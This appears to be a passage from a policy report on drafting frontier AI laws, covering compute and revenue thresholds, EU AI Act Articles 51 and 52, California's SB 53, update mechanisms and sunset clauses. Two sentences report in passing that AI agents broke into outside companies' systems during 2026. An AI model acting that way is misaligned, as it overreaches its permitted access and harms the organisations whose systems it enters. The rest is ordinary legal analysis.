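Some people, including Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan in 2025, have argued for going further and making the company the main subject of the law. They reason that many risks depend on how a developer behaves across all its work, including how it protects its models from theft, what it uses them for internally and how it decides that one is ready to release. A threshold for individual models can miss much of this behavior.

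Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 falls below the American threshold. OpenAI is still a large frontier developer because of its other models, but the state laws require its safety framework and reports to cover only frontier models. If the estimate is right, OpenAI could legally leave GPT-5 out of both. A law that applied to companies rather than models could require a plan for everything a covered developer builds. It would also make distillation and chains of smaller models less useful for avoiding the rules, at least for companies already covered.

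Such a law still needs a way to choose the companies, and revenue alone would bring in thousands of firms that don't train AI models. Spending on AI development is a better criterion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, keeps a compute test and adds a spending test. To count as a large frontier developer, a company would need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over the preceding 36 months. A "very large" developer would need $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $14 billion on research compute in 2024 and 2025 alone, so it would meet the higher spending threshold even without counting salaries.

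The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, took the bill from one part of their earlier Great American AI Act draft. The draft stayed closer to the state laws' $500 million test, but from the start it also exempted frontier developers with revenue below $50 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

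A spending test can exclude small developers, as a revenue test does, but with fewer mistaken exclusions. If 10^26 operations cost $6.4 million in 2030, a university or startup that trains one such model will still have spent far less than $1 billion, while a laboratory with rich investors could spend more than $1 billion before it has a product. The FRONTIER Act would also recalculate a developer's status every month, which avoids waiting for a calendar year to end. But it would require $50 million in revenue as well, which loses part of the advantage of a spending test, because a laboratory with no sales would stay out of the upper tiers however much it spent.

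Spending is also an imperfect measure, because outsiders can't easily check it and companies have some freedom in deciding which costs count as AI development. The bill's definition includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a developer near the threshold would move closer to heavier regulation by testing its models more thoroughly. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds to account for inflation and efficiency, but never lower them, so its sponsors are in effect predicting that dangerous models will remain expensive to develop.

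### Dangerous models from developers with little revenue

The main objection to a revenue test is that revenue has no direct connection to danger. *More on SB 53* says that a model above the compute threshold "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it". The commentary is skeptical of the whole law and presents the risks as small, but the argument is stronger for people who take the risks seriously. A new laboratory may have less experience with security than OpenAI or Google, and less of a reputation to lose.

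Under the joint test, a smaller developer still has to report critical incidents, publish basic information and not retaliate against whistleblowers, but the state cannot fine it for ignoring these duties. This weakens the argument by the test's defenders that smaller developers are still covered. Extending the existing penalties to every frontier developer would fix much of the problem without burdening small firms much, since the duties are light.

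Another reply is that frontier training is so expensive that a developer will soon need either large sales or a rich parent company, and the affiliate rule covers the parent. That is probably true over several years, but OpenAI's finances at the release of GPT-4 show that a developer can lead the field before it has much revenue, while investors fund its work.

The best defense of the revenue threshold is that it helps smaller companies compete. Writing a framework, assessing risks and paying auditors costs money, which established companies can more easily afford, so imposing heavy duties on every company could protect the established ones from challengers. Even *More on SB 53* accepts a practical case for the exemption on these grounds. But this argument supports helping companies with few resources, and revenue is a poor measure of resources when a company with no sales can raise $3 billion.

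The laws apply to any developer, foreign or American, whose models are accessible to users in the three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, and the revenue definition isn't limited to American sales. A large Chinese technology company with a model above 10^26 operations could therefore be in the upper tier. A foreign laboratory that gives its models away could stay in the lower tier, unless it has an affiliate with large revenues. A government laboratory might be exempt from the laws in New York and Illinois, which define a "person" to include only nongovernmental organizations. Removing the revenue test would formally place more foreign developers in the upper tier, but a state would still have to collect fines from companies that may have no staff or property in the United States.

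## Writing a mechanism to update the threshold

Drafters who expect a threshold to become outdated can include a mechanism in the law for updating it. These mechanisms differ in who may change the threshold, what prompts a change, when it must be made, and what happens to the threshold if nobody acts.

| Mechanism | Who may change the number | What prompts a change | By when | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
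| Power to amend (EU AI Act, US order of 2023) | A regulator | The regulator's own view that the technology has moved on | No date | The old number stays |
| Duty to recommend (California's SB 53) | The legislature, on advice from a state department | A yearly report | Advice by January 1, 2027, and every year after; no date for the legislature | The old number stays |
| Automatic indexing | Nobody; a formula does it | The calendar | On dates set in the law | The number keeps moving, even if the formula is wrong |
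| Relative threshold | In effect, whoever trains the largest model | A new largest training run | As soon as the run becomes known | The number keeps moving with the field |

The last column has mattered most so far because regulators and legislatures have been slow to act, and under nearly all the AI rules in force, the existing threshold stays in place until they do.

### Reasons to move a threshold up or down

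Before changing a threshold, a regulator has to know whether to raise or lower it, and Heim and Koessler found that this isn't obvious. The first factor they consider is better knowledge of the risks. Today's thresholds are precautionary, because regulators cover large models that they suspect might be dangerous. If testing shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, regulators can raise the threshold, and Heim and Koessler expect better knowledge to push it upward over time.

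Better algorithms are the main reason to lower the threshold, since a given capability takes less compute each year. But the rate of improvement is only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because the harm a capability can do also depends on the world around it. If AI helps people defend computer networks as much as it helps attackers, or if institutions learn to cope with a kind of misuse, the same capability becomes less dangerous. If more people become willing and able to misuse AI, it becomes more dangerous.

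Cheaper chips let more developers reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler accept that this may be a reason to raise it, to reduce the burden on small developers and the regulator, but point out that raising it means accepting more risk. Better algorithms also bring in more developers, so they can justify raising the threshold as well as lowering it.

Heim and Koessler thought US officials should check at least every couple of months whether the 2023 order's threshold needed changing. The threshold was still 10^26 operations when President Trump revoked the order.

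### How the EU can change 10^25

The European Commission has had the power to update its threshold since August 2024, longer than any other regulator of AI models. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the stricter class of models with systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

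Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it to reflect the state of the art. The wording is mandatory ("shall adopt"), but the Commission decides when a change is necessary and has no deadline for deciding. A European Commission (2025) list of questions and answers says the Commission must review the Act's list of high-risk uses every year, but the answer mentions no such schedule for the compute threshold.

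To change the threshold, the Commission would adopt a delegated act, which alters limited parts of an EU law without a new law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. That is quick for EU legislation, but a delegated act adopted in the first week of December 2026 would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest. The objection period alone is longer than the interval Heim and Koessler suggest between reviews.

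The European Commission says it can add further thresholds as well as adjust the existing one, and Article 51 lets it add benchmarks and other indicators.

The guidance in Article 51 lists "increased hardware efficiency" as a reason to update the threshold. Heim and Koessler suspect this reflects a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation doesn't make a model of a given size any riskier. They also criticize the guidance for leaving out two other reasons to update, which are better knowledge of which models are risky and changes in how well society can cope with them.

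### Exceptions in both directions

The Act provides a way to correct the threshold for individual models. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. With the notification, the developer may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the stricter class. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer must base its case on what the model can do.

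The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It weighs factors such as test results, the number of users and access to tools. The Commission considers that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

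These exceptions make the EU's threshold less important than the American ones. Under the state laws, a dangerous model at 9 × 10^25 operations does not count as a frontier model, and no official can designate it as one. The EU's corrections take staff time, however, and work best if they are rare. A developer has a natural argument for an exception when only two or three models are above the threshold and its model is clearly weaker than the others. Forecasts of the number of models suggest that most models above the threshold will soon be well behind the frontier, so being behind would no longer make a model exceptional.

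### What the number was supposed to follow

When negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the Commission expected the threshold to cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A year later, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still attributed the models with systemic risk to "a handful of companies" and described 10^25 as the level the Act "initially" sets. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models above that level, from 12 developers.

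Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the number was for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced models at any given time. They argue that if legislators had meant the best models of 2024, the text would have given a date, for the sake of legal certainty. On this reading, the definition changes as models improve, but the presumption attached to it uses a fixed number, which will stop matching the definition unless the Commission keeps adjusting it.

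The size of the adjustment depends on the threshold's purpose. In 2023, the threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute. If it is meant to stay at half the compute of the largest model, it should rise to about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, half that of Grok 4, the largest in Epoch AI's summary. If it is meant to cover any model as capable as one trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and efficiency has tripled each year, it should have fallen to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 700.

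Heim and Koessler's reading fits the text better and favors a higher threshold, but raising the threshold too far could miss some of the best models. They sorted possible thresholds into those above, at and below the frontier, which they placed at 10^25 to 10^26 operations in 2024. They thought a threshold below the frontier would be very cautious and the most likely to burden harmless models. The EU has left its threshold unchanged, so it is now below the frontier as measured by the largest training runs. It is much less far behind the best models, because GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and would have been missed by a threshold of 2.5 × 10^26.

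### The review since 2025

Complaints about the EU AI Act's compute threshold began before the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (February 2025) said that efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning were undermining the threshold, and that the Commission was short of resources.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in July, in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold for another reason, to ease the burden on local firms. French officials probably had in mind Mistral, a French company and Europe's best-known developer of language models. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Act already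 gave them a narrow way to do so. The Commission planned to brief the member states on September 18, 2025, and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules.

Safety researchers and governments worried about competitiveness both wanted to revise the threshold, but they could still disagree about the new number. Someone whose main concern is efficient small models has no reason to support a higher threshold unless something else covers those models.

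The Commission had also said it would clarify how it classifies models, with help from a research project at the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. That work had not led to a new threshold by December 2026.

In February 2026 the review appeared on an internal list of the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, including fines, came first, while work on the criteria for systemic risk had low priority. That low priority is awkward because a higher compute threshold would make the Commission rely more on those criteria to catch dangerous models below it.

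By April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission still hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi called the issue an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market.

The EU then amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus but left the threshold unchanged. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to Articles 51 and 52. When the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on August 2, the threshold was still 10^25.

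As of early December 2026, three years after the political agreement, there is no public sign that the threshold has changed from the number negotiators chose. The AI Board, on which the member states sit, met on November 18. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a review of technological developments in its account of the meeting, but not a new threshold.

### Has the Commission designated any model?

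No designation has been publicly confirmed. Models can still be in the stricter class, because a model above 10^25 FLOP is presumed to belong there without a decision by the Commission. Designation is for models that the presumption misses or whose developers failed to notify the Commission.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. No official list seems to have appeared, so the public can't tell how many developers have notified the Commission, or whether any has persuaded it not to classify a model as having systemic risk. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that, after a summer of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, a spokesperson emphasized that the Commission could restrict or even recall models. It also reports that the Commission declined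 to say which model versions were available in the EU.

The missing list also matters for the threshold. If most developers of models just above 10^25 FLOP had successfully rebutted the presumption, that would be good evidence for raising the threshold. If the Commission had needed to designate several models below it, that would be evidence against raising it. Without the list, outsiders have neither kind of evidence.

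### Advice to a legislature

Changing the threshold in California's SB 53 requires a new law. Under the act, the state's Department of Technology must assess the evidence every year and recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

The law sets clearer aims for the department than Article 51 does. Under the law, the definition of a frontier model should apply to models at the frontier of AI development. Developers should be able to tell early, if possible before training, whether the law will cover them. The test should be simple, with results that outsiders can verify. The department must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards, and follow a federal definition where that is consistent with the law's purposes.

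These instructions make it unlikely that the department will recommend replacing compute. With a capability test, developers can't know before training whether the law will cover them, and the test is neither simple nor easy to check from outside. A higher compute threshold would fit the instructions better, now that the largest training runs are well above 10^26, but it would put models like GPT-5 even further out of scope.

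The process is also slow. If the legislature acted on the first report during 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect in January 2028, about 27 months after the governor signed SB 53. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training run would grow about 37-fold in that time. Legislators may also ignore the report. Still, the annual deadline requires somebody to review the threshold and state a view on it, and Article 51 contains no such requirement.

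Some American proposals combine advice with a delegated power to make rules. Under the draft Great American AI Act, the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, would recommend updates to key definitions each year from January 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Secretary of Commerce could write rules to implement the act, for instance on which changes to a model count as "substantial". New York's RAISE Act also provides for rulemaking. Such rules can change which models a law covers even when its numerical threshold is fixed, because coverage depends on how developers count operations and when a modified model counts as new.

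### Formulas and moving targets

A law could index its threshold so that it rises each year without anyone having to act. If the threshold starts at T and is multiplied by g each year, it will be T × g^t after t years. None of the main AI rules does this for compute.

A formula that raises the threshold at a fixed rate is itself a forecast, and its errors compound. Suppose the EU had decided in December 2023 to raise its threshold of 10^25 FLOP fourfold a year, the growth rate that Heim and Koessler and many others used at the time. The threshold would now be 6.4 × 10^26, higher than the compute of Grok 4. A law meant to cover the handful of leading models would cover none of the models in Epoch AI's data. With the fivefold rate that Epoch AI estimates today, the threshold would be about 1.25 × 10^27. Inflation indexing works because it uses prices that statisticians measure every month,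 but nobody publishes a reliable official series for training compute.

A relative threshold avoids this kind of error because it uses the actual size of the largest run. Heim and Koessler would still let regulators adjust it, since it can't reflect new knowledge about risk.

With Grok 4 as the largest model, a threshold at one tenth of its training compute would be 5 × 10^25 operations, and GPT-5 would be slightly above it. If a rival then trained a model with 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which is one outside guess about Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the threshold would rise to 1.3 × 10^26 and GPT-5 would fall out of scope, though nothing about GPT-5 had changed. OpenAI couldn't have predicted this when it planned the training run, because the threshold depended on a figure that a competitor kept secret. A regulator could collect the figures in confidence and announce only the resulting threshold,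 but anyone could multiply it by ten and learn the size of the largest run.

The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 used another moving reference point. It required licenses for exporting the weights of closed models if training took more than 10^26 operations, but didn't restrict open models, whose weights anyone can download. It tied the limit for closed models to the best open ones, on the reasoning that guarding a closed model achieves little if a foreign buyer can download something just as good.

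For an export control, this is a better trigger for an update than "the state of the art", because it follows from the purpose of the rule. Open releases are also public, though officials would still have had to judge how open and closed models compared. The link could only loosen the control, since nobody can take back weights that thousands of people have copied. The link suits safety rules less well, because a closed model that is no stronger than the best open one may still need testing, and the release of a dangerous open model would relax the rule just when the danger had spread.

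The link never changed the threshold. When the rule came out, the largest open model with a published training compute figure was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the effective limit was still 10^26 FLOP. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Legal certainty against accuracy

Companies plan large training runs months in advance and want to know which duties will come with the model. They can work this out if the threshold is a constant such as 10^25, but not if it changes without warning. This is the best argument for leaving the number alone, though it is stronger against some changes than others.

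Raising a threshold rarely disrupts anyone's plans, because developers whose models leave the stricter class just stop work they had already budgeted for. Lowering one can subject a model already on sale to the stricter rules, when its developer never ran the required tests and may no longer have the staff or records to do so. A lower threshold therefore needs a notice period or an exemption for existing models, though an exemption would leave out some of the models that prompted the change.

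A threshold meant to track the largest training run becomes outdated quickly. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, a threshold reviewed annually is too low by a factor of five just before each review, and one reviewed every two years is too low by a factor of 25.

Changes to a threshold that are small relative to the growth in compute can still matter a lot to companies with models near it. In mid-2025, raising the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have put nearly half of the models with numerical estimates on Epoch AI's list below the threshold.

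The objection that updates make the rules less certain is fairly weak if the updates follow a schedule. If a regulator could change the threshold only each January, with six months' notice, developers could plan around the date. The objection is much stronger against an open-ended power like the Commission's. Since at least July 2025, developers in Europe have had to prepare for a threshold that most people consider outdated, knowing that it might rise but not when or how far.

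### Why an update power may go unused

One explanation for the Commission's inaction is its workload. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. They had to prepare for enforcement while investigating the year's incidents. The Commission had also not yet asked for technical standards for general-purpose models as of October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

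Raising or lowering the threshold is also politically unattractive. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, which makes a lower threshold hard to propose. But a higher one would have released models from scrutiny in the same months that AI agents were breaking into companies' systems. Leaving the threshold unchanged offends fewer people than either change and doesn't require anyone to sign a decision.

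A better reason to hesitate over raising the threshold is the burden of proof. A developer has to show that a model above the threshold is harmless, while the Commission has to show that a model below it deserves designation. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would put most of the models on Epoch AI's list below it, and the Commission would have to make the case against any dangerous ones among them. For a regulator with a few dozen evaluators, a threshold that covers too many models creates less work than one that covers too few, provided the regulator can deal with rebuttals quickly. Keeping 10^25 for now is therefore defensible, and the Commission could give this as its reason.

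Any new threshold would also need evidence, and developers hold most of it. In an open letter that Uuk reports, The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute. Without that capacity, the Commission would choose a threshold using figures from the companies it would affect.

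Regulators can regularly revise a technical limit, as the US government did for decades with its limits on computer exports. The European Commission can revise its threshold for AI models but has no deadline for doing so. California's Department of Technology has a deadline but lacks the authority to make the change. A drafter could authorize one body to change the threshold and require it to decide every year whether to do so, publishing its reasons either way.

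## Setting start dates and sunset clauses

Drafters also make forecasts when they set the dates in an AI law. When they choose a start date, they predict that companies will know by then what the law requires, that the regulator will have enough staff to enforce it, and that any technical standards it relies on will exist. When they add a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, they predict how long the rule will suit the technology. Start dates have caused more trouble so far. The EU, for example, postponed one of its most important start dates six days before it was due to arrive.

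### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems. Developers originally had until August 2, 2026 to comply for systems that perform sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, and until August 2, 2027 for systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices.

The Act states its requirements in general terms, such as that a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows them can presume that it complies. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Some governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would supervise companies.

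In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the rules apply to sensitive uses six months after it decided that adequate standards or other guidance existed, and to products twelve months after. Without that decision, the rules would apply to sensitive uses in December 2027 and to products in August 2028.

This was close to what Ranchordas (2015), in *Innovation Experimentalism*, calls a sunrise clause, a provision that takes effect only once a condition is met. Such a clause lets lawmakers avoid regulating too early while telling an industry what to prepare for. Ranchordas sees little difficulty with objective conditions, but more with ones that depend on an official's judgment. The Commission's condition was a judgment about whether the support was "adequate", and the Commission was responsible for some of that support. Companies would also have had as little as six months' notice.

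Parliament and the Council turned the two latest possible dates into fixed ones. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made these changes:

| Rule | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |
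| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | 4 months |

The delay nearly came too late. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but disagreed about the list of regulated products. Parliament adopted the text on June 16 and the Council on June 29. The regulation is dated July 8, appeared in the Official Journal on July 24 and took effect on July 27. Until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would almost certainly move. The next deadline will be harder to believe, because companies that prepared on time spent money early and those that bet on a delay were right.

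### Did the delay fix anything?

The Commission argued that companies couldn't reasonably comply without standards and supervisors. The same argument appears in the recitals of the final regulation. According to them, keeping the original date would have risked a significant increase in costs and endangered the rules' effective start.

The regulation narrowed the law's scope as well as delaying it. An AI component that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, and machinery moves to its own safety legislation. The Commission can also limit requirements that duplicate those in other product laws. These changes make it partly unfair to say, as critics did, that the regulation postponed the law without fixing it. But a company selling hiring software will face much the same requirements in December 2027 as it would have faced in August 2026.

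The new dates also depend on the standards being ready in time, which is the forecast that failed before. The recitals set no deadline for the standards and say only that the Commission should have supporting measures ready "in due time". The deadlines in the regulation leave little room for delay. For example, guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due on September 2, 2027, three months before the first rules apply. The Commission's strong case that August 2026 was too early isn't evidence that December 2027 is late enough. If the standards are late again, legislators will have to pass another amendment. The original proposal had the same latest dates, so it wouldn't have avoided this either.

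Postponing the start also exempts more systems. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. The regulation clarifies that one lawful sale is enough to protect every later copy of the same type and model. Developers of systems for sensitive uses therefore have 16 more months to put exempt products on the market. The exemption does limited damage if AI products change quickly, as legislators presumably expected, but it also gives a company a reason not to redesign an old system. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.)

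Colorado also postponed its rules for high-risk AI, moving the start date of its 2024 law from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Legislators then replaced the law before companies had to comply. A postponement can therefore be a first step toward rewriting a law, and companies that expect a rewrite have even less reason to prepare early.

### The case for laws that expire

A permanent law continues until a legislature repeals it, whereas a temporary one ends unless the legislature passes it again. This matters because blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. An early example of a time limit is in the US Constitution, which restricts army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would force Congress to debate the army regularly.

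*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) argues that the renewal vote on a temporary law is most useful when lawmakers were likely to get the first vote wrong. By the time of renewal they have more information, and any initial overreaction to a new danger may have faded. Expiry can also make lobbyists more honest, since they will have to deal with the same legislators again. Gersen therefore favors temporary laws as the normal response to newly recognized risks. More honest lobbying would be valuable in AI, where developers know far more about their models than legislators do.

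Passing a law twice may not take more effort overall. Gersen points out that a temporary law is usually easier to pass initially, and that opponents have little reason to fight for repeal when they can wait for it to expire.

Better information helps only if legislators use it, and they often don't. Congress let some tax benefits lapse, but it renewed a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that the credit had little effect on employers. In the 1970s and 1980s, many US states added sunset clauses to get rid of outdated programs and agencies. According to Ranchordas, legislatures repeatedly renewed most of these programs and agencies.

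Ranchordas proposes treating a temporary rule as an experiment. Lawmakers would set the criteria for success in advance, publish an evaluation, and explain any decision that went against its findings. Ideally, they would also apply the rule to only some companies and compare them with the rest. This comparison would be difficult for frontier AI, because there are too few developers for a good one and an exempt developer might build the most dangerous model. The other steps would be easy to write into an AI law.

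### Lobbying and compliance

In *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues against most sunset clauses, partly because they give legislators leverage over interest groups. Politicians can ask a company that benefits from a law for something in return each time the law needs renewal. Gersen is less worried, because groups should be willing to pay less for a shorter-lived law, though more of them may be able to afford to take part.

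The main risk of a sunset clause in an AI safety law is probably that companies will lobby to let the law expire. They would only need to block the renewal bill, and if recent trends continue, they will be much richer by then than when the law passed. Supporters would have to win a majority again, perhaps after several years in which the law had prevented the accidents that would have shown it was needed.

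Kysar also doubts that lawmakers can choose the right length for a clause, and warns that expiry dates disrupt planning. But Kysar's objections are weaker for emergencies and experiments, and much AI regulation is close to an experiment. Ranchordas (2015), in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations*, suggests that some temporary uncertainty may make the law more certain in the long run, by keeping it up to date as society changes.

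Weak compliance may be a more serious problem for AI. Gersen points out that companies may do too little to comply with a costly rule if they expect it to lapse. The rule then looks less effective than a permanent one would have, and legislators may end it for that reason. A similar problem affected American tax credits for wind power, which came up for renewal every three years. As Ranchordas notes, a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop, so doubts about renewal slowed long-term investment.

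Developers have more reason to wait out a temporary law when compliance takes longer. A developer can write a safety framework in weeks, and will probably do so even if the law has only two years left. Protecting a model from a foreign intelligence service may take years of work on buildings, hardware and staff, so a developer might put it off until a short rule expires. Gersen thinks legislators learn most from temporary laws when the important information comes from sources other than the law itself, such as scientific research. That is largely true of AI, because researchers will go on testing models whether or not companies take a temporary rule seriously.

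### Sunset clauses in AI laws

Few enacted AI laws seem to have sunset clauses, and none of the state laws on frontier developers appears to. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which requires some businesses to disclose their use of generative AI, does have one. The act was due to expire in May 2025, but that spring legislators extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. The clause did lead them to revise the law, although one year was little time to gather evidence.

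The European Commission's power to change the EU AI Act's compute threshold lasts for five years from August 1, 2024, but it renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the end. This reverses the usual default of a sunset clause, under which a power lapses if no one acts. The Commission must still report on its delegated powers nine months before the first five years end, around November 2028, even if it has never used this one.

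The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Anyone who released such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, according to AGORA.

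The program would end seven years after enactment "unless renewed by Congress". The bill also provides for the review that Gersen and Ranchordas want. The department would have 90 days to set up the program, and within 360 days of enactment it would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It would then update its recommendations at least once a year. The first report could draw on about nine months of testing, and by the time Congress debated renewal, there could be nearly seven years of results.

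Congress could act on these reports at any time, but it wouldn't have to vote until the seventh year. In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the covered systems, including a new compute threshold, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. The bill therefore requires new evidence every year but makes it hard for the department to act on it.

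### How long a clause should last

Ranchordas advises lawmakers to match a temporary rule's length to the speed of change in the industry, but also to leave enough time for meaningful results. For AI these aims conflict, because the largest training run grows so much over even a short clause:

| Length of clause | At 4-fold growth a year | At 5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 times | 5 times |
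| 3 years | 64 times | 125 times |
| 7 years | About 16,000 times | About 78,000 times |

Suppose a three-year sunset clause began when the largest training run was the size of Grok 4's, about 5 × 10^26 operations. By the time the clause expired, the largest run would be between 3.2 × 10^28 and 6.3 × 10^28 operations. A threshold of 10^26 would have fallen from a fifth of the largest run to less than a three-hundredth.

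A threshold also starts to go out of date when legislators choose it, before the law takes effect. New York's RAISE Act has an 18-month lag between passage and start date. With that lag, a three-year sunset clause would expire four and a half years after legislators chose the threshold, and the largest training run would by then have grown about 500 to 1,400 times.

The seven-year figures are hardly realistic, because chips and electricity will limit growth long before then. But even if the largest training run grew only as fast as recent sales of AI computing power, about 2.5-fold a year, it would grow about 16-fold in three years, which is a large change for a rule with a fixed threshold.

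A drafter can also decide how much growth to allow and calculate the sunset date from that. If the largest training run may grow at most tenfold before lawmakers reconsider a threshold, the clause can last only 17 to 20 months at four- to fivefold growth a year, less than a two-year term of Congress. Few legislatures could evaluate and renew a whole law that often, and companies would have little reason to make long-term investments in complying with it.

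A sunset clause is a poor way to keep a compute threshold current. A regulator can instead review the threshold every year, while a sunset clause of perhaps five to seven years makes lawmakers decide whether the whole program is still worth having. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to this arrangement, but it would need to give the Department of Energy more freedom to change the threshold.

Drafters should also consider what would happen if lawmakers failed to agree on renewal. If the testing program lapsed, the government would lose its access when models were more capable than ever. If a temporary federal ban on state AI laws lapsed, states could regulate again. The House passed a ten-year ban of this kind in 2025. Expiry is safer when lawmakers would accept the rules that return. For a safety program, Congress could get much of the benefit of a sunset clause by requiring a vote by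 a certain date and keeping the program in force until it voted.

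## Writing definitions that survive new kinds of AI

Legislators can define AI by naming techniques, such as machine learning, or by describing what the software does, such as making predictions or decisions. A company can check its software against a list of techniques, but the list leaves out any that researchers invent later. A description of what the software does lasts longer, but it may also cover ordinary programs that nobody meant to regulate.

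### The 2021 proposal

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act combined the two. It defined an AI system as software that could generate "content, predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives set by people, and that was built with at least one technique listed in an annex. Minimize Regret's blog post *Everything is an AI Technique* (2021) quotes the annex's three groups: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, such as expert systems; and statistical approaches, including search and optimization.

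According to slides by the Commission official Salvatore Scalzo, the definition was meant to be neutral enough to cover techniques not yet known, while the annex was meant to provide legal certainty. Under the proposal's recitals, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, the Commission would keep the list up to date through delegated acts.

The annex was so broad that it gave companies little certainty. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical approach to make a prediction, so it arguably counted as AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021), the Council of the EU's collection of governments' comments, Ireland warned that the definition could capture ordinary automated processes. Most such software would have had no new duties, because the heavy ones applied only to high-risk uses. But a simple spreadsheet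 that ranked job applicants might have faced the same requirements as a neural network.

The Council of the EU modified the definition in a 2021 compromise text, before ChatGPT existed. The final version, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, has no list of techniques. It describes a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The definition now distinguishes AI from other software mainly by the word "infers", and the recitals exclude programs that only follow rules people wrote.

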